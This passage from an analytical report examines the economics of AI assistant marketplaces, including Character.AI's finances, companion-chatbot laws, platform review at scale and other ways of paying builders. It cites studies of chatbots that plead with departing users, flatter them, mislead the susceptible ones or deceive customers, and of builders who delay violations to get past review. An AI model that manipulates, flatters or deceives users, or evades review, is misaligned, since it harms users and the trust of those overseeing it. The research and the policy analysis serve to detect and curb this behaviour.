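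| 3,000 | $3.50 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 6,000 | −$2.50 | $2.50 | $5.50 |

A subscriber becomes unprofitable after 4,750 messages. A user who sees advertisements becomes profitable after 1,000, and one who buys credits after 500. The advertising result is sensitive to how often advertisements appear. If the platform showed one after every third message, each message would bring in 0.17 cents and cost 0.2 cents, so heavy use would increase the loss.

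Suppose the pirate captain's builder adds a hook that raises a user's messages from 300 to 600 a month. The hook costs the subscription platform 60 cents a month, but earns the advertising platform 15 cents and the credit platform 30 cents.

The subscription platform may still want the hook if it keeps people subscribed longer. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and, at $8.90 a month, brings in $89 in profit. The hook cuts monthly profit to $8.30, but the platform still comes out ahead if the hook also lowers the cancellation rate slightly, to below about 9.3%.

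A platform that wants to save on inference can also limit messages, without judging what any assistant says. A limit would stop the most expensive users, but the pirate could go on making everyone else feel guilty for leaving. It would also cut off a student who was using a tutor heavily before an exam.

### Character.AI's accounts

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that the platform had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives more figures from the declaration, taken from reporting by the news site 404 Media. The table shows monthly averages calculated from its eight-month totals of $56.1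 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff.

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | 2.8 |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |
| Operating costs implied by these figures | 13.3 to 14.3 |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, average for the same months | 2.5 |

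Revenue was about 44 cents per monthly user, while computing alone cost about 58 cents. Rijo puts computing at 45% of costs. If that share applies to the same eight months, total costs were about $125 million, and roughly $49 million went to things other than computing and staff.

The company began selling advertisements in mid-2025, and its monthly income from them grew fivefold by August 2026, but this still covered only about 36% of the average computing bill. If advertising income and computing costs both rose in proportion to use, advertisements would have had to earn nearly three times as much per message to cover the cost of extra use by free users. The real gap was probably somewhat smaller, because the computing bill includes use by subscribers, who may not have seen advertisements.

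Heavy use by subscribers was much less of a problem. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* reports that the service handled more than a billion queries a day, which implies a computing cost of about 0.023 cents per query. At that rate, a subscriber paying $9.99 a month would have to send more than 40,000 queries a month before the computing cost matched the fee. The estimate is rough because the query count may come from a different period and some of the computing may have served other purposes.

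Character.AI therefore had a financial reason to discourage long chats among free users, at least until it could show them more advertisements or make replies cheaper. It did both, and according to Bot Mutiny, it made replies cheaper by moving chats to cheaper processors and adapting open models instead of developing its own. Its computing bill had been $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million in 2025. The company could make these savings without stopping its characters from pleading with users to stay.

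Shorter chats would not have been enough to save the company either. Its monthly loss in August was larger than its average computing bill, so it would probably have lost money even if replies had cost it nothing to generate.

404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users' complaints about advertisements, content filters, age checks and a replacement model that one user found generic. Character.AI introduced safety measures and cost cuts close together, so we can't tell from these complaints how many users restraint alone would drive away. The company also ended open-ended chats for minors in late 2025, yet its revenue was higher the following August. More marketing and the new advertisements may have offset any revenue it lost from minors.

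### Lawsuits and the sale

Families sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots led teenagers to harm or kill themselves. In May 2026 Pennsylvania also sued, over a bot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The plaintiffs sued the company even though users create most of its characters. A platform therefore has a legal reason for restraint that an anonymous builder may not have.

The lawsuits also made the company harder to sell. According to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026), an investment bank approached about 28 potential buyers and partners before the bankruptcy and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. A later banker told the court that those approached had liked the product and its engaged users but considered the "litigation and regulatory overhang" too great.

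That banker was trying to persuade the court to approve a short auction, which was a reason to stress how thoroughly the company had already searched for a buyer. The company's finances could also have put buyers off. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them. The case is good evidence that legal trouble can reduce a platform's value, but it doesn't show that a more restrained Character.AI would have survived.

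The auction found a buyer who plans to keep the platform running. On December 2, 2026, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney will separately pay $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

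The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed the sale of user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company says minors' accounts won't transfer to the buyer.

### Rivals that charge for use

Wrtn, a Korean company, charges credits for every message in its story apps. By Sacra's earlier figures, two of its apps brought in over $16 per monthly user in April 2026, more than 35 times what Character.AI earned per user in August. Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage* adds that Wrtn's North American app reached $7.2 million a month by August and that the company expected $145 million in revenue for the year.

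These figures don't show that Wrtn makes a profit, and its long stories are expensive to generate. But if users pay more for each message than Wrtn spends to generate it and reward the creator, longer stories increase the company's profit. Under Isekai Zero's terms, for example, if a hook leads a user to spend another $10 worth of credits, the platform keeps $1.61 and the creator gets about 58 cents. So the platform's direct gain from the hook is larger than the creator's.

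Besides using credits, a platform can make heavy use affordable by lowering its computing costs, as Chai does by running smaller models of its own. Chai reached about $40 million in annual revenue with over 10 million users, according to Sacra. If those are monthly users, each brings in at most about 33 cents a month, less than at Character.AI. When replies are cheap to produce, a platform has less financial reason to discourage long chats, however it charges.

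### Why platforms tolerate hooks

A platform that depends on a few popular assistants may hesitate to discipline their builders. In the earlier example of a store where use is as uneven as on Character.AI, each of the top 16 builders would account for about 5% of the total. If one of them took their users to a rival, an advertising or credit platform could lose about 5% of its revenue. Wrtn already pays creators more for exclusive work, which suggests it values them enough to compete for them.

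Growth gives platforms another reason to be lenient with builders. Companion apps earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). A young company trying to gain users in that market may accept losses or legal risks that an established one wouldn't. Some platforms also compete by having fewer rules. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI* describes a permissive policy as part of the product for niche adult platforms.

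Such platforms aren't entirely free to set their own rules, however. Sacra also points out that smaller apps often rent their models from other companies, which can change their prices and policies. A provider worried about its own reputation could therefore impose restraint on a platform that doesn't want it.

Fear of losing users also gives a platform some reason to restrain its builders, but mainly from clumsy attempts to keep users talking. The farewell experiments suggest that a platform that watched only cancellations would have a reason to ban chatbots from pleading that they need the user, but not from promising one more thing before the user leaves.

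### Legal duties

Few of the laws and inquiries that cover companion chatbots restrict engagement directly.

| Rule or inquiry | What it requires concerning engagement | Date or status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Break reminders for known minors | In force since January 2026 | Normally the platform |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies must explain how they make money from engagement | Orders issued in September 2025 | Those companies |
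| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Break reminders and an easy way to leave | Draft published in December 2025 | The service provider |
| EU AI Act | No manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Ban in force since February 2025 | Potentially both |
| EU Digital Services Act | No deceptive or manipulative platform interfaces | In force | The platform |

California came close to a much stronger rule. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have made platforms take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have required regular outside audits.

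The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on free-speech grounds. In comments quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), it argued that the government would need a compelling reason to restrict this kind of speech, and that chatbot addiction wasn't clearly serious enough to justify restricting it for all users, including adults. The objection has some force, because the clause could have covered an invitation to continue a good story as well as a guilt trip. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The Assembly narrowed it considerably, and the final law contains neither the engagement clause nor the audits.

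The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) still requires a default reminder to take a break at least every three hours during continuing chats, if the platform knows that the user is a minor. The average Character.AI user would finish for the day before the reminder appeared. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that whether a platform "knows" someone's age may depend on what information it collects, which could give platforms a reason to avoid collecting information that reveals age.

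The law also requires measures against suicide and self-harm content, and people injured by a violation can sue and recover at least $1,000 for each one. In the earlier example, an advertising platform earns that much in a month from 1,000 users who send 3,000 messages each, so repeated violations could quickly cost more than the extra use brings in. But people can sue only over what the law forbids, and it doesn't forbid leaving a user with a cliffhanger at bedtime.

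SB 243 places these duties on the "operator" who makes a companion chatbot platform available. Someone who builds a pirate chatbot on someone else's marketplace probably isn't an operator. A builder who offers the pirate on their own website might be, since the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the term as covering any entity that deploys such a chatbot. The law would probably not cover the bookkeeping assistant, because it exempts bots used only for purposes such as business operations or productivity.

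The Federal Trade Commission's orders require information about child safety and engagement, not changes in design. The answers could still lead to enforcement if they reveal unlawful conduct. More state chatbot laws are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026).

China's draft went further than California's final law because its protections weren't limited to minors. Under the draft, providers would have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave or make dependence a design goal. The ban on obstruction could cover the pirate's pleas at bedtime. The final wording may differ.

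The EU has no law in force specifically against addictive chatbots. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to supplying an AI system as well as using one, so it could apply to a builder who instructs an assistant to manipulate people. Long chats alone wouldn't violate it, and a few lost hours of sleep might not be enough harm either. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design more directly, but it isn't yet law.

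## How much can platform review catch in a very large store?

A platform that pays builders by usage could use review to remove assistants that chase engagement too aggressively. Researchers have tested review in stores for voice assistants, custom GPTs and agent tools, but those tests covered privacy, security and banned content. No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers catch assistants that flatter users or plead with them to stay, so the evidence on those behaviors is indirect.

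### From submission to removal

According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a builder who wants to list a plugin in OpenAI's directory first verifies their identity, as a person or a business, and then uploads the plugin. OpenAI's software checks the listing details and scans any "skills" in the package, which are written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. If the plugin connects to a server that the builder runs, the software also scans the tools that server supplies, such as an invoice search.

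People then review the plugin. If it uses a server, the builder supplies a test account, a video and eight test cases, five that the plugin should handle and three that it should refuse. A bookkeeping plugin might have to find an invoice in one case and refuse to transfer money in another. Because the builder writes the cases, they probably won't test whether the plugin goes along with a user who hopes to deduct a family holiday. Plugins that contain only skills need neither the cases nor the video, even though a builder could easily write an instruction such as "agree with the user" in a skill.

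A builder can appeal a rejection by replying to the email that explains it. To change the wording of the description or skills after approval, the builder must upload a new version, which is checked and reviewed separately. Changes on the server get less attention. OpenAI scans the server every day, and eligible changes to its tools go live once they pass automated checks. If these checks flag a change, OpenAI holds it back until the builder fixes it or wins an appeal. OpenAI can also remove a plugin after approving it.

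User reports can catch some of what these checks miss. OpenAI let users report GPTs from the day the GPT Store opened, alongside human and automated review. Scatter Lab, the Korean company that runs the story app zeta, asks for users' cooperation in its *zeta Usage Policy (for English Version Users)* because its safety measures "cannot anticipate or address every situation". But people are probably more likely to report an insult than a compliment or a welcome but wrong answer about their taxes.

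### Which plugin rules touch engagement

Several of OpenAI's current rules for plugins could restrain engagement hooks, although OpenAI wrote them for other purposes.

| Rule | What it could stop | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisements | Long chats that exist to show ads | Long chats that raise use for other reasons |
| No unrelated content | A bookkeeping plugin that brings up a game | A cliffhanger in a story the user asked for |
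| No attempt to redirect the interaction | A new topic in reply to a goodbye | Praise for whatever the user is doing |
| Accurate and relevant results | Approval of a false tax deduction | Flattery around a correct answer |
| No requests for the full chat history | Some ways of finding a user's weaknesses | Weaknesses that show in the current request |

None of the rules mentions flattery, emotional dependence or time spent. One rule protects other builders by forbidding a plugin from manipulating how the model chooses between plugins. Plugins must also follow OpenAI's general usage policies and be suitable for users as young as 13, which might give a reviewer grounds to reject a clingy character.

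A reviewer could apply the ban on redirecting to the pirate captain if it answered every goodbye with a treasure map. The builder could reply that people want treasure maps from a pirate. The rule comes under a heading about respecting the user's intent, so the dispute would be about what the user wanted.

OpenAI doesn't pay plugin builders by usage, but the hope of better placement still gives them some reason to test these limits. *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the directory that plugins now use, says the company was experimenting with usage patterns as one signal for suggesting apps during a chat.

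### What the app stores report

Apple runs one of the largest review operations, and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives its totals.

| Apple's App Store in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps in the store | 2,172,472 |
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
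| Apps restored after an appeal | 423 |

Apple reviewed about 25,000 app submissions a day, so some review is possible even in a store with a million assistants. Apple rejected 23% of the submissions, citing performance in nearly two-thirds of the rejections and safety in about 7%. Fraud and a cleanup of outdated apps accounted for 98% of removals.

The number of apps Apple restored was only 1.6% of the number whose removal builders appealed. Apple says this is because most of the appeals involved illegal or fraudulent apps. A marketplace that removed assistants for being too flattering would probably lose a larger share of appeals, because excessive flattery is more open to reasonable disagreement than credit card theft.

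Totals like these don't measure how much gets through. Deceptive apps still pass Apple's mix of human and AI review from time to time, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). Google blocked over 1.75 million apps from its Play store in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It had blocked 2.36 million apps the year before, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Google credits its defenses with deterring people from trying, but the number would also fall if more bad apps got past the checks.

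### When researchers tested the reviewers

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested Amazon's review of skills, the add-ons for its Alexa voice assistant, by submitting 234 that each broke one of its content or privacy rules. Amazon approved 193 on the first attempt and the other 41 after the researchers changed them so that the violation appeared later in use. Google was stricter with add-ons for its assistant, but still approved 148 of 381, including 44 of the 180 for children.

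Amazon's testers normally heard fewer than three replies from a skill before deciding whether to approve it. They also relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own skills. When researchers submitted 20 skills from one account in ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, Amazon approved them all the same day. These tests took place between April 2019 and July 2020, while Amazon was paying the developers of its most-used skills. Amazon told the researchers it had since added checks.

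In *SkillDetective* (2022), Young, Liao and colleagues built software that talked to 54,055 Alexa skills already in the store and found that 6,079 of them (11%) broke at least one rule. Both findings are old, and an assistant built on a language model has far more possible replies than a scripted Alexa skill, so a reviewer would learn even less from three of them.

The closest test of an agent marketplace is an audit of the GPT Store. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" and tested 782 of the GPTs they found. For each GPT, a language model wrote five direct requests, tailored to the GPT's description, that invited it to break OpenAI's rules on romance, privacy or academic cheating. The same model then judged the answers, and a GPT failed if any of its five answers broke a rule.

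The audit failed 58.7% of the GPTs. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those related to hacking or coding. These rates don't describe the whole store, because the researchers searched for words that were likely to turn up violations. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", yet anyone, including a reviewer, could find them by typing "girlfriend" into the store's search box.

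Rodriguez and colleagues then put the same requests to the ordinary GPT-4 model. They could repeat 688 of the 782 tests. Custom GPTs had failed 382 of these, and ordinary GPT-4 failed 348 of those 382, or 91%. So most of the builders hadn't created the problem, and removing their GPTs wouldn't have solved it. The share might be lower for engagement hooks, because the researchers asked each GPT directly for something forbidden, whereas a builder can make an assistant flatter or plead with users who asked for neither. Some romantic GPTs did go beyond the base model, for example by adding links to similar chatbots elsewhere.

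The researchers reported the violations to OpenAI, which asked them to fill in a public form for each GPT. Two weeks later, OpenAI had removed seven GPTs. The store's reporting system evidently wasn't set up for one reporter to submit the hundreds of reports that an automated audit produces.

### Scanners that disagree

In 2026, researchers audited stores of agent skills, mostly for malware and data theft. The audits show what happens when software reviews a very large catalogue, though these dangers are much more clearly defined than flattery.

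Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills. The stores' own scanners flagged 46.8% as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When the researchers compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

Most of the flags were probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model examine the surrounding project, including its documentation and other code. Only 15 still looked suspicious. A skill that handles passwords may look alarming on its own but make sense in a password manager. However, this method could also clear a malicious skill that an attacker has placed in a convincing project. The analysis also left out ClawHub, whose skills lack this surrounding context.

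*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of the store at the time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but the researchers ran out of time to check everything their software had flagged. They also saw the same malicious skills reappear under new names and accounts. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), which covers several stores, many of the flagged skills were openly described with words such as "stealer", while 82 hid their purpose behind a useful function.

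A manipulative assistant would nearly always belong with those 82. The pirate captain does tell stories, and its bedtime plea is one line among thousands that users enjoy.

### Why hooks are harder to find than banned content

A reviewer can recognize malware in the code or a slur in a single reply. A hook may appear only at certain moments. In the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai's app gave a manipulative reply to 13.5% of goodbyes and PolyBuzz's to 59%. If a share $r$ of goodbyes gets such a reply, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent tests is

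$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

| Share of goodbyes with a manipulative reply | Chance of seeing one in 3 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 93% | 4 |
| 13.5% | 35% | 21 |
| 2% | 6% | 149 |

Some engagement tactics appear only when the user says goodbye, so a reviewer who never does would miss them, however long the test. Others take longer to appear. An AI companion may become possessive only after weeks of affectionate chat, and reviewers don't usually have that much time.

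Hooks can also depend on the user. The last row of the table would apply to a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which treated most users properly but misled the 2% who rewarded it. Even a tester who sampled ten users at random would have an 82% chance of picking none of the susceptible ones.

Some assistants also depend on code that the reviewer can't inspect. OpenAI can read a GPT's instructions, which an outside auditor can't, but it can't so easily read the code on a builder's server. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) found that many custom GPTs connected to outside services. Poe's server bots run entirely on the builder's code. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this kind of design made certification of voice-assistant skills seem almost intractable.

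Amazon and Google let developers of voice skills change their code after approval without another review. OpenAI's daily scans of plugin servers are an improvement, but they mainly cover each tool's name, description and inputs. A builder might be able to change the text a tool returns without changing any of those. Switching to a new underlying model can also change the assistant.

Reviewers may also disagree with each other. Before their audit, Rodriguez and colleagues had three people label the same 30 exchanges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.826 for direct requests but only 0.126 for requests framed as stories or role-play. The researchers left the story and role-play requests out of the main audit. A marketplace for characters can't exclude role-play, because nearly everything its assistants write is role-play.

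### A million agents

Suppose a store lists one million assistants and 2% of them, or 20,000, are manipulative. A scanner detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then produces

$$0.8 \times 20{,}000 = 16{,}000$$

correct flags and

$$0.05 \times 980{,}000 = 49{,}000$$

false ones. Three-quarters of the flagged assistants have done nothing wrong, although the scanner is right about 95% of harmless assistants. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, the 65,000 flags take about 10,800 hours.

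Six people, each working 1,800 hours a year, could do that work. Rodriguez and colleagues put the wages for a five-minute human check at about $1.25, so the whole job would cost roughly $160,000. Apple and Google evidently spend far more on review.

The result depends on the invented rates, though, and on how the platform sets the scanner.

| Case | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Hours of checking |
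|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16,000 | 49,000 | 4,000 | 10,800 |
| Only 0.2% are manipulative | 1,600 | 49,900 | 400 | 8,600 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 4,000 | 4,300 |
| 95% detected, 15% false alarms | 19,000 | 147,000 | 1,000 | 27,700 |

In the second case, only 3% of the flags are correct, so people would spend almost all their time clearing good assistants and might start to clear everything by habit. In the last case, review catches three-quarters of the assistants the original scanner missed, but takes more than twice as much checking.

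Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, the platform removes 14,400 manipulative assistants and 4,900 good ones. About a quarter of the builders who lose their income would lose it by mistake, and they would have much stronger grounds for appeal than most developers Apple removes for fraud.

The platform would also have to repeat its review, because builders keep changing their assistants. Monthly checks would take 130,000 hours a year, or the work of about 72 people. If the scanner's mistakes were independent from month to month, a harmless assistant would have a 46% chance of at least one false flag in a year. But the scanner would probably flag the same unusual assistants repeatedly, which is easier for the platform to handle but harder on their builders.

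Ten minutes per flag may also be too short. It's enough for a GPT called "girlfriend", but a reviewer might need to read several long conversations to judge whether a companion isolates its users. At an hour per flag, the original 65,000 flags would take 36 people a full year to review.

### Reviewing the biggest earners

A platform that pays builders by usage already knows which assistants are used most, because it needs those figures to calculate payments. If use were as uneven as on Character.AI, the top 16,000 assistants in a store of a million would account for more than 80% of use. About nine full-time reviewers could spend an hour on each of those assistants every year.

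A violation in a popular assistant would usually reach more people, but popularity doesn't show which assistants are safe. In an audit of the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 30.4% broke security rules and only 9.9% had no findings. Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no relationship between a GPT's number of chats and whether it followed OpenAI's rules.

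Builders could also stay below the threshold for review by publishing the same assistant ten times under different names. The platform could counter this by adding up the earnings of each verified person or company, which makes identity checks more useful here than they are for judging a single assistant. Builders with several accounts would still be a problem, as they are on ClawHub.

Assistants below the threshold would get only automated checks. Together they might account for less than a fifth of usage, but they could still have a great many users. A companion with few users can also seriously harm someone who talks to it every night.

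### Simulating long conversations

Several of the earlier studies had a language model play the user, and a platform can do the same for as long as it likes. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) describes a version that could suit a marketplace. It gives a model a custom set of rules, tests it in multi-turn conversations, and has another model score how well the replies follow them.

Short automated tests are cheap. The audit of custom GPTs cost 1.25 cents per GPT for writing the requests and judging the answers, so a million would cost $12,500, plus whatever it costs to produce the answers. Long conversations are much more expensive, because the model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Suppose each exchange adds 300 tokens (words or parts of words). Over 100 exchanges, the assistant reads

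$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}515{,}000$$

tokens. At the $2.50 per million that Rodriguez and colleagues used for their costs, one such conversation costs about $3.80 to read, compared with about one cent for five exchanges. One long conversation with each of a million assistants would cost $3.8 million. For the 16,000 most used, it would cost about $61,000. Cached conversations and cheaper models would lower both figures.

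Test conversations can be shorter if the tester knows when to look for hooks. The farewell audit found large differences between apps after only four exchanges and a goodbye. A marketplace could use similar tests for other moments when a hook would increase usage. A simulated user could mention a friend's party to a jealous companion, ask the bookkeeping assistant to approve a false deduction, or write that it's two in the morning. Since hooks may depend on the user, some of the simulated users should be lonely, trusting or easily flattered.

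The marketplace could run the same tests on the underlying model without the builder's instructions. If the plain model flatters 40% of simulated users and the customised assistant flatters 42%, there is little reason to punish the builder. If the assistant flatters 80%, the instructions are probably the cause. With this comparison, reviewers don't have to decide how much flattery is too much in the abstract, although they still need to agree on what counts as flattery.

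Builders would adapt to a fixed set of tests. They could write an assistant that behaves well with new users, much as Cheng and colleagues delayed their violations. It would help to change the tests often and to give some simulated users a history of earlier chats.

### Watching live use

A platform can avoid some of these problems by checking real conversations. Even if a builder's code runs on an outside server, the assistant's replies have to pass through the platform to reach the user. The platform can therefore use software to track what the assistant writes after the code changes, and to which users.

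Live checks also capture enough rare moments to test popular assistants. In the earlier example, the pirate's 200 users say goodbye about 1,200 times a month, or 40 times a day. If the pirate replied to 13.5% of those goodbyes with a plea, a reviewer would need 21 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take about half a day to collect. For an assistant with 20 goodbyes a month, it would take just over a month.

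The platform could also look for signs in what users write. An assistant whose users often have to say goodbye twice, as many did in the farewell experiment, deserves a closer look, and software can count repeated goodbyes without judging the story. This wouldn't catch a successful cliffhanger, because its readers stay without protest. It also wouldn't catch sycophancy, such as endorsing a false tax deduction, which software would need the tax rules to detect.

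Companies already monitor live use for more serious dangers. According to OpenAI's *our commitment to community safety*, the company takes action, including revoking access, when it detects that someone may be using its tools to plan violence. People may accept that more readily than software that scans their companion chats for signs of dependence. Such scanning would also give a platform that sells advertisements a list of its most dependent users, which it could misuse. The platform could reduce both problems by keeping only counts for each assistant and deleting what it learns about each person.

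Another drawback of monitoring is that the platform can find an engagement hook only after someone has encountered it, so monitoring is better suited to catching changes made after approval than to replacing the first review.

### Limits that builders can't override

The provider of the underlying model can also restrict what every assistant does, whatever instructions its builder writes. The audit of custom GPTs gives some reason to expect this to work, since most of the violations also appeared in GPT-4 itself. Changing that one model could have fixed many of them at once, without reviewers having to find each one in the store.

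According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment to the chatbot, and now tests internally for replies that could reinforce unhealthy dependence. These changes concern the default model's behavior, and don't show what happens when a builder tells the model to be a jealous girlfriend.

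How well a model keeps to a limit despite contrary instructions varies greatly by model and task. In Petrova and Burden's sales tests, two of the eight models almost never seriously harmed or deceived the customer, while the other six did so much more often. Aithos found worse results when it gave models tasks that EU law forbids. Even the most compliant model broke the law half the time, and no model ever refused the task of exploiting elderly people, according to TechRepublic's *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows*.

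Milder hooks are harder to rule out in the model because users sometimes want them. A limit on jealousy would spoil many novels, and a limit on agreement could make an assistant argue with users who are right. A narrower rule seems more practical. For example, the model could write a pirate who begs the cabin boy not to leave the ship, but it would have to let the user go when the user says goodnight. Flourish's clean record in the farewell audit suggests this is achievable. A platform could also test such a rule cheaply, since it knows exactly when the rule applies.

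A limit built into a model affects only the builders who use it. If a model's polite goodbyes reduce the number of messages a builder gets on Poe, the builder could switch to another model. To apply the limit to every builder, Poe would have to require it of every model it accepts or check replies before passing them on.

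## Which other ways of paying builders would weaken the pull?

Besides reviewing assistants to catch engagement hooks, a platform could weaken builders' reason to write them by changing what it pays for. Most of the evidence on other payment rules comes from music streaming and customer service, and none of it shows how builders would change their assistants in response.

| Payment rule | What it rewards | How a builder could game it | What the platform must measure | Best suited to |
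|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale or subscription | Purchases and renewals | Overpromising, or pleading with users who want to cancel | Sales and refunds | A tutor or tax helper sold for a season |
| Fixed license fee | Whatever wins the platform's approval | Neglecting the assistant after signing | Quality, through expert review | A tax helper or a companion |
| Pay per completed task | Finished tasks | Making failures look finished | Whether the work is correct | A tax helper |
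| Pay weighted by delayed ratings | Users who are still glad weeks later | Begging for good ratings | Opinions, including those of people who left | A tutor, and with care a companion |
| Usage pay with a cap per user | Many users, each up to the cap | Publishing copies or creating fake users | Each user's messages | A tutor or a companion |
| Pool divided user by user | A large share of each user's activity | Turning users against other assistants | Each user's messages to every assistant | A store with many kinds of assistant |

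### Sales and fixed fees

A one-time price removes the reward for extra messages, but each reply still costs money. At 0.1 cents per reply, a user who sends a pirate assistant 300 messages a month uses up a $3 purchase in ten months. After that, whoever pays for inference loses money until the user leaves.

A monthly subscription avoids that problem but gives the builder a reason to talk users out of canceling, as some companion apps already try to do. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that payment by the token encourages long-winded replies, while subscriptions can lead a provider to save money by lowering quality. A tax helper's users, for example, might not notice if its provider switched to a cheaper, less accurate model.

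Selling directly is hardest for builders who can't afford to pay for inference before they have customers. Tchuente Mondjo (2026), in *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure*, proposes that platforms provide their models for free and take perhaps 20–30% of what builders earn. A simple example in the same paper suggests that a platform would want more. If computing costs the platform a fraction $c$ of revenue, its most profitable commission is

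$$\frac{1+c}{2},$$

which is 60% when $c$ is 0.2, and never less than half. At 60%, builders put in only 40% of the effort they would make with no commission. The example leaves out builders who would quit, which would push the commission down.

The platform might pay a builder a fixed license fee, such as $100 a month, for the right to offer an assistant. The builder then earns nothing from extra messages, much as with the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for the contractor. But if the platform renews only the most-used assistants, builders have the same reason as before to raise usage, so the platform needs another way to judge quality. An accountant who charges $60 an hour could spend half an hour checking a tax helper's answers for $30. The platform could afford such a check for each of 100 licensed assistants, but checking a million would cost $30 million.

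A fixed fee also suits a companion, which produces nothing else that a platform could easily count. However, the builder would have little reason to keep improving the companion.

### Paying for finished tasks

Intercom sells businesses a customer-service agent called Fin and charges 99 cents for each question it resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges only once per conversation, so a conversation of ten messages earns no more than a conversation of two. Under this rule, the builder of a bookkeeping assistant would have a good reason to make it resolve questions quickly.

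It is hard to tell when a task is finished. Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. It cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation with the problem. But if a frustrated customer gives up, the business still pays, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

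Suppose Fin has 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 problems and passes 250 customers to human staff without charge. The other 150 customers give up, and 30 of them later return. Intercom earns about $713, of which $119 comes from the 120 who never return. If half of the 250 had given up for good instead of reaching a person, Intercom would have earned $124 more. This rule can therefore reward making customers give up, whereas pay by usage rewards keeping them in a conversation. Nothing suggests that Intercom does this on purpose, and the businesses that pay for Fin can look up every conversation they were charged for.

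The definition of success can also change. Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has charged when its assistant, Fin, hands a customer to a person, if the business designed that step into a procedure. Intercom still doesn't charge when Fin hands over a customer because it can't help.

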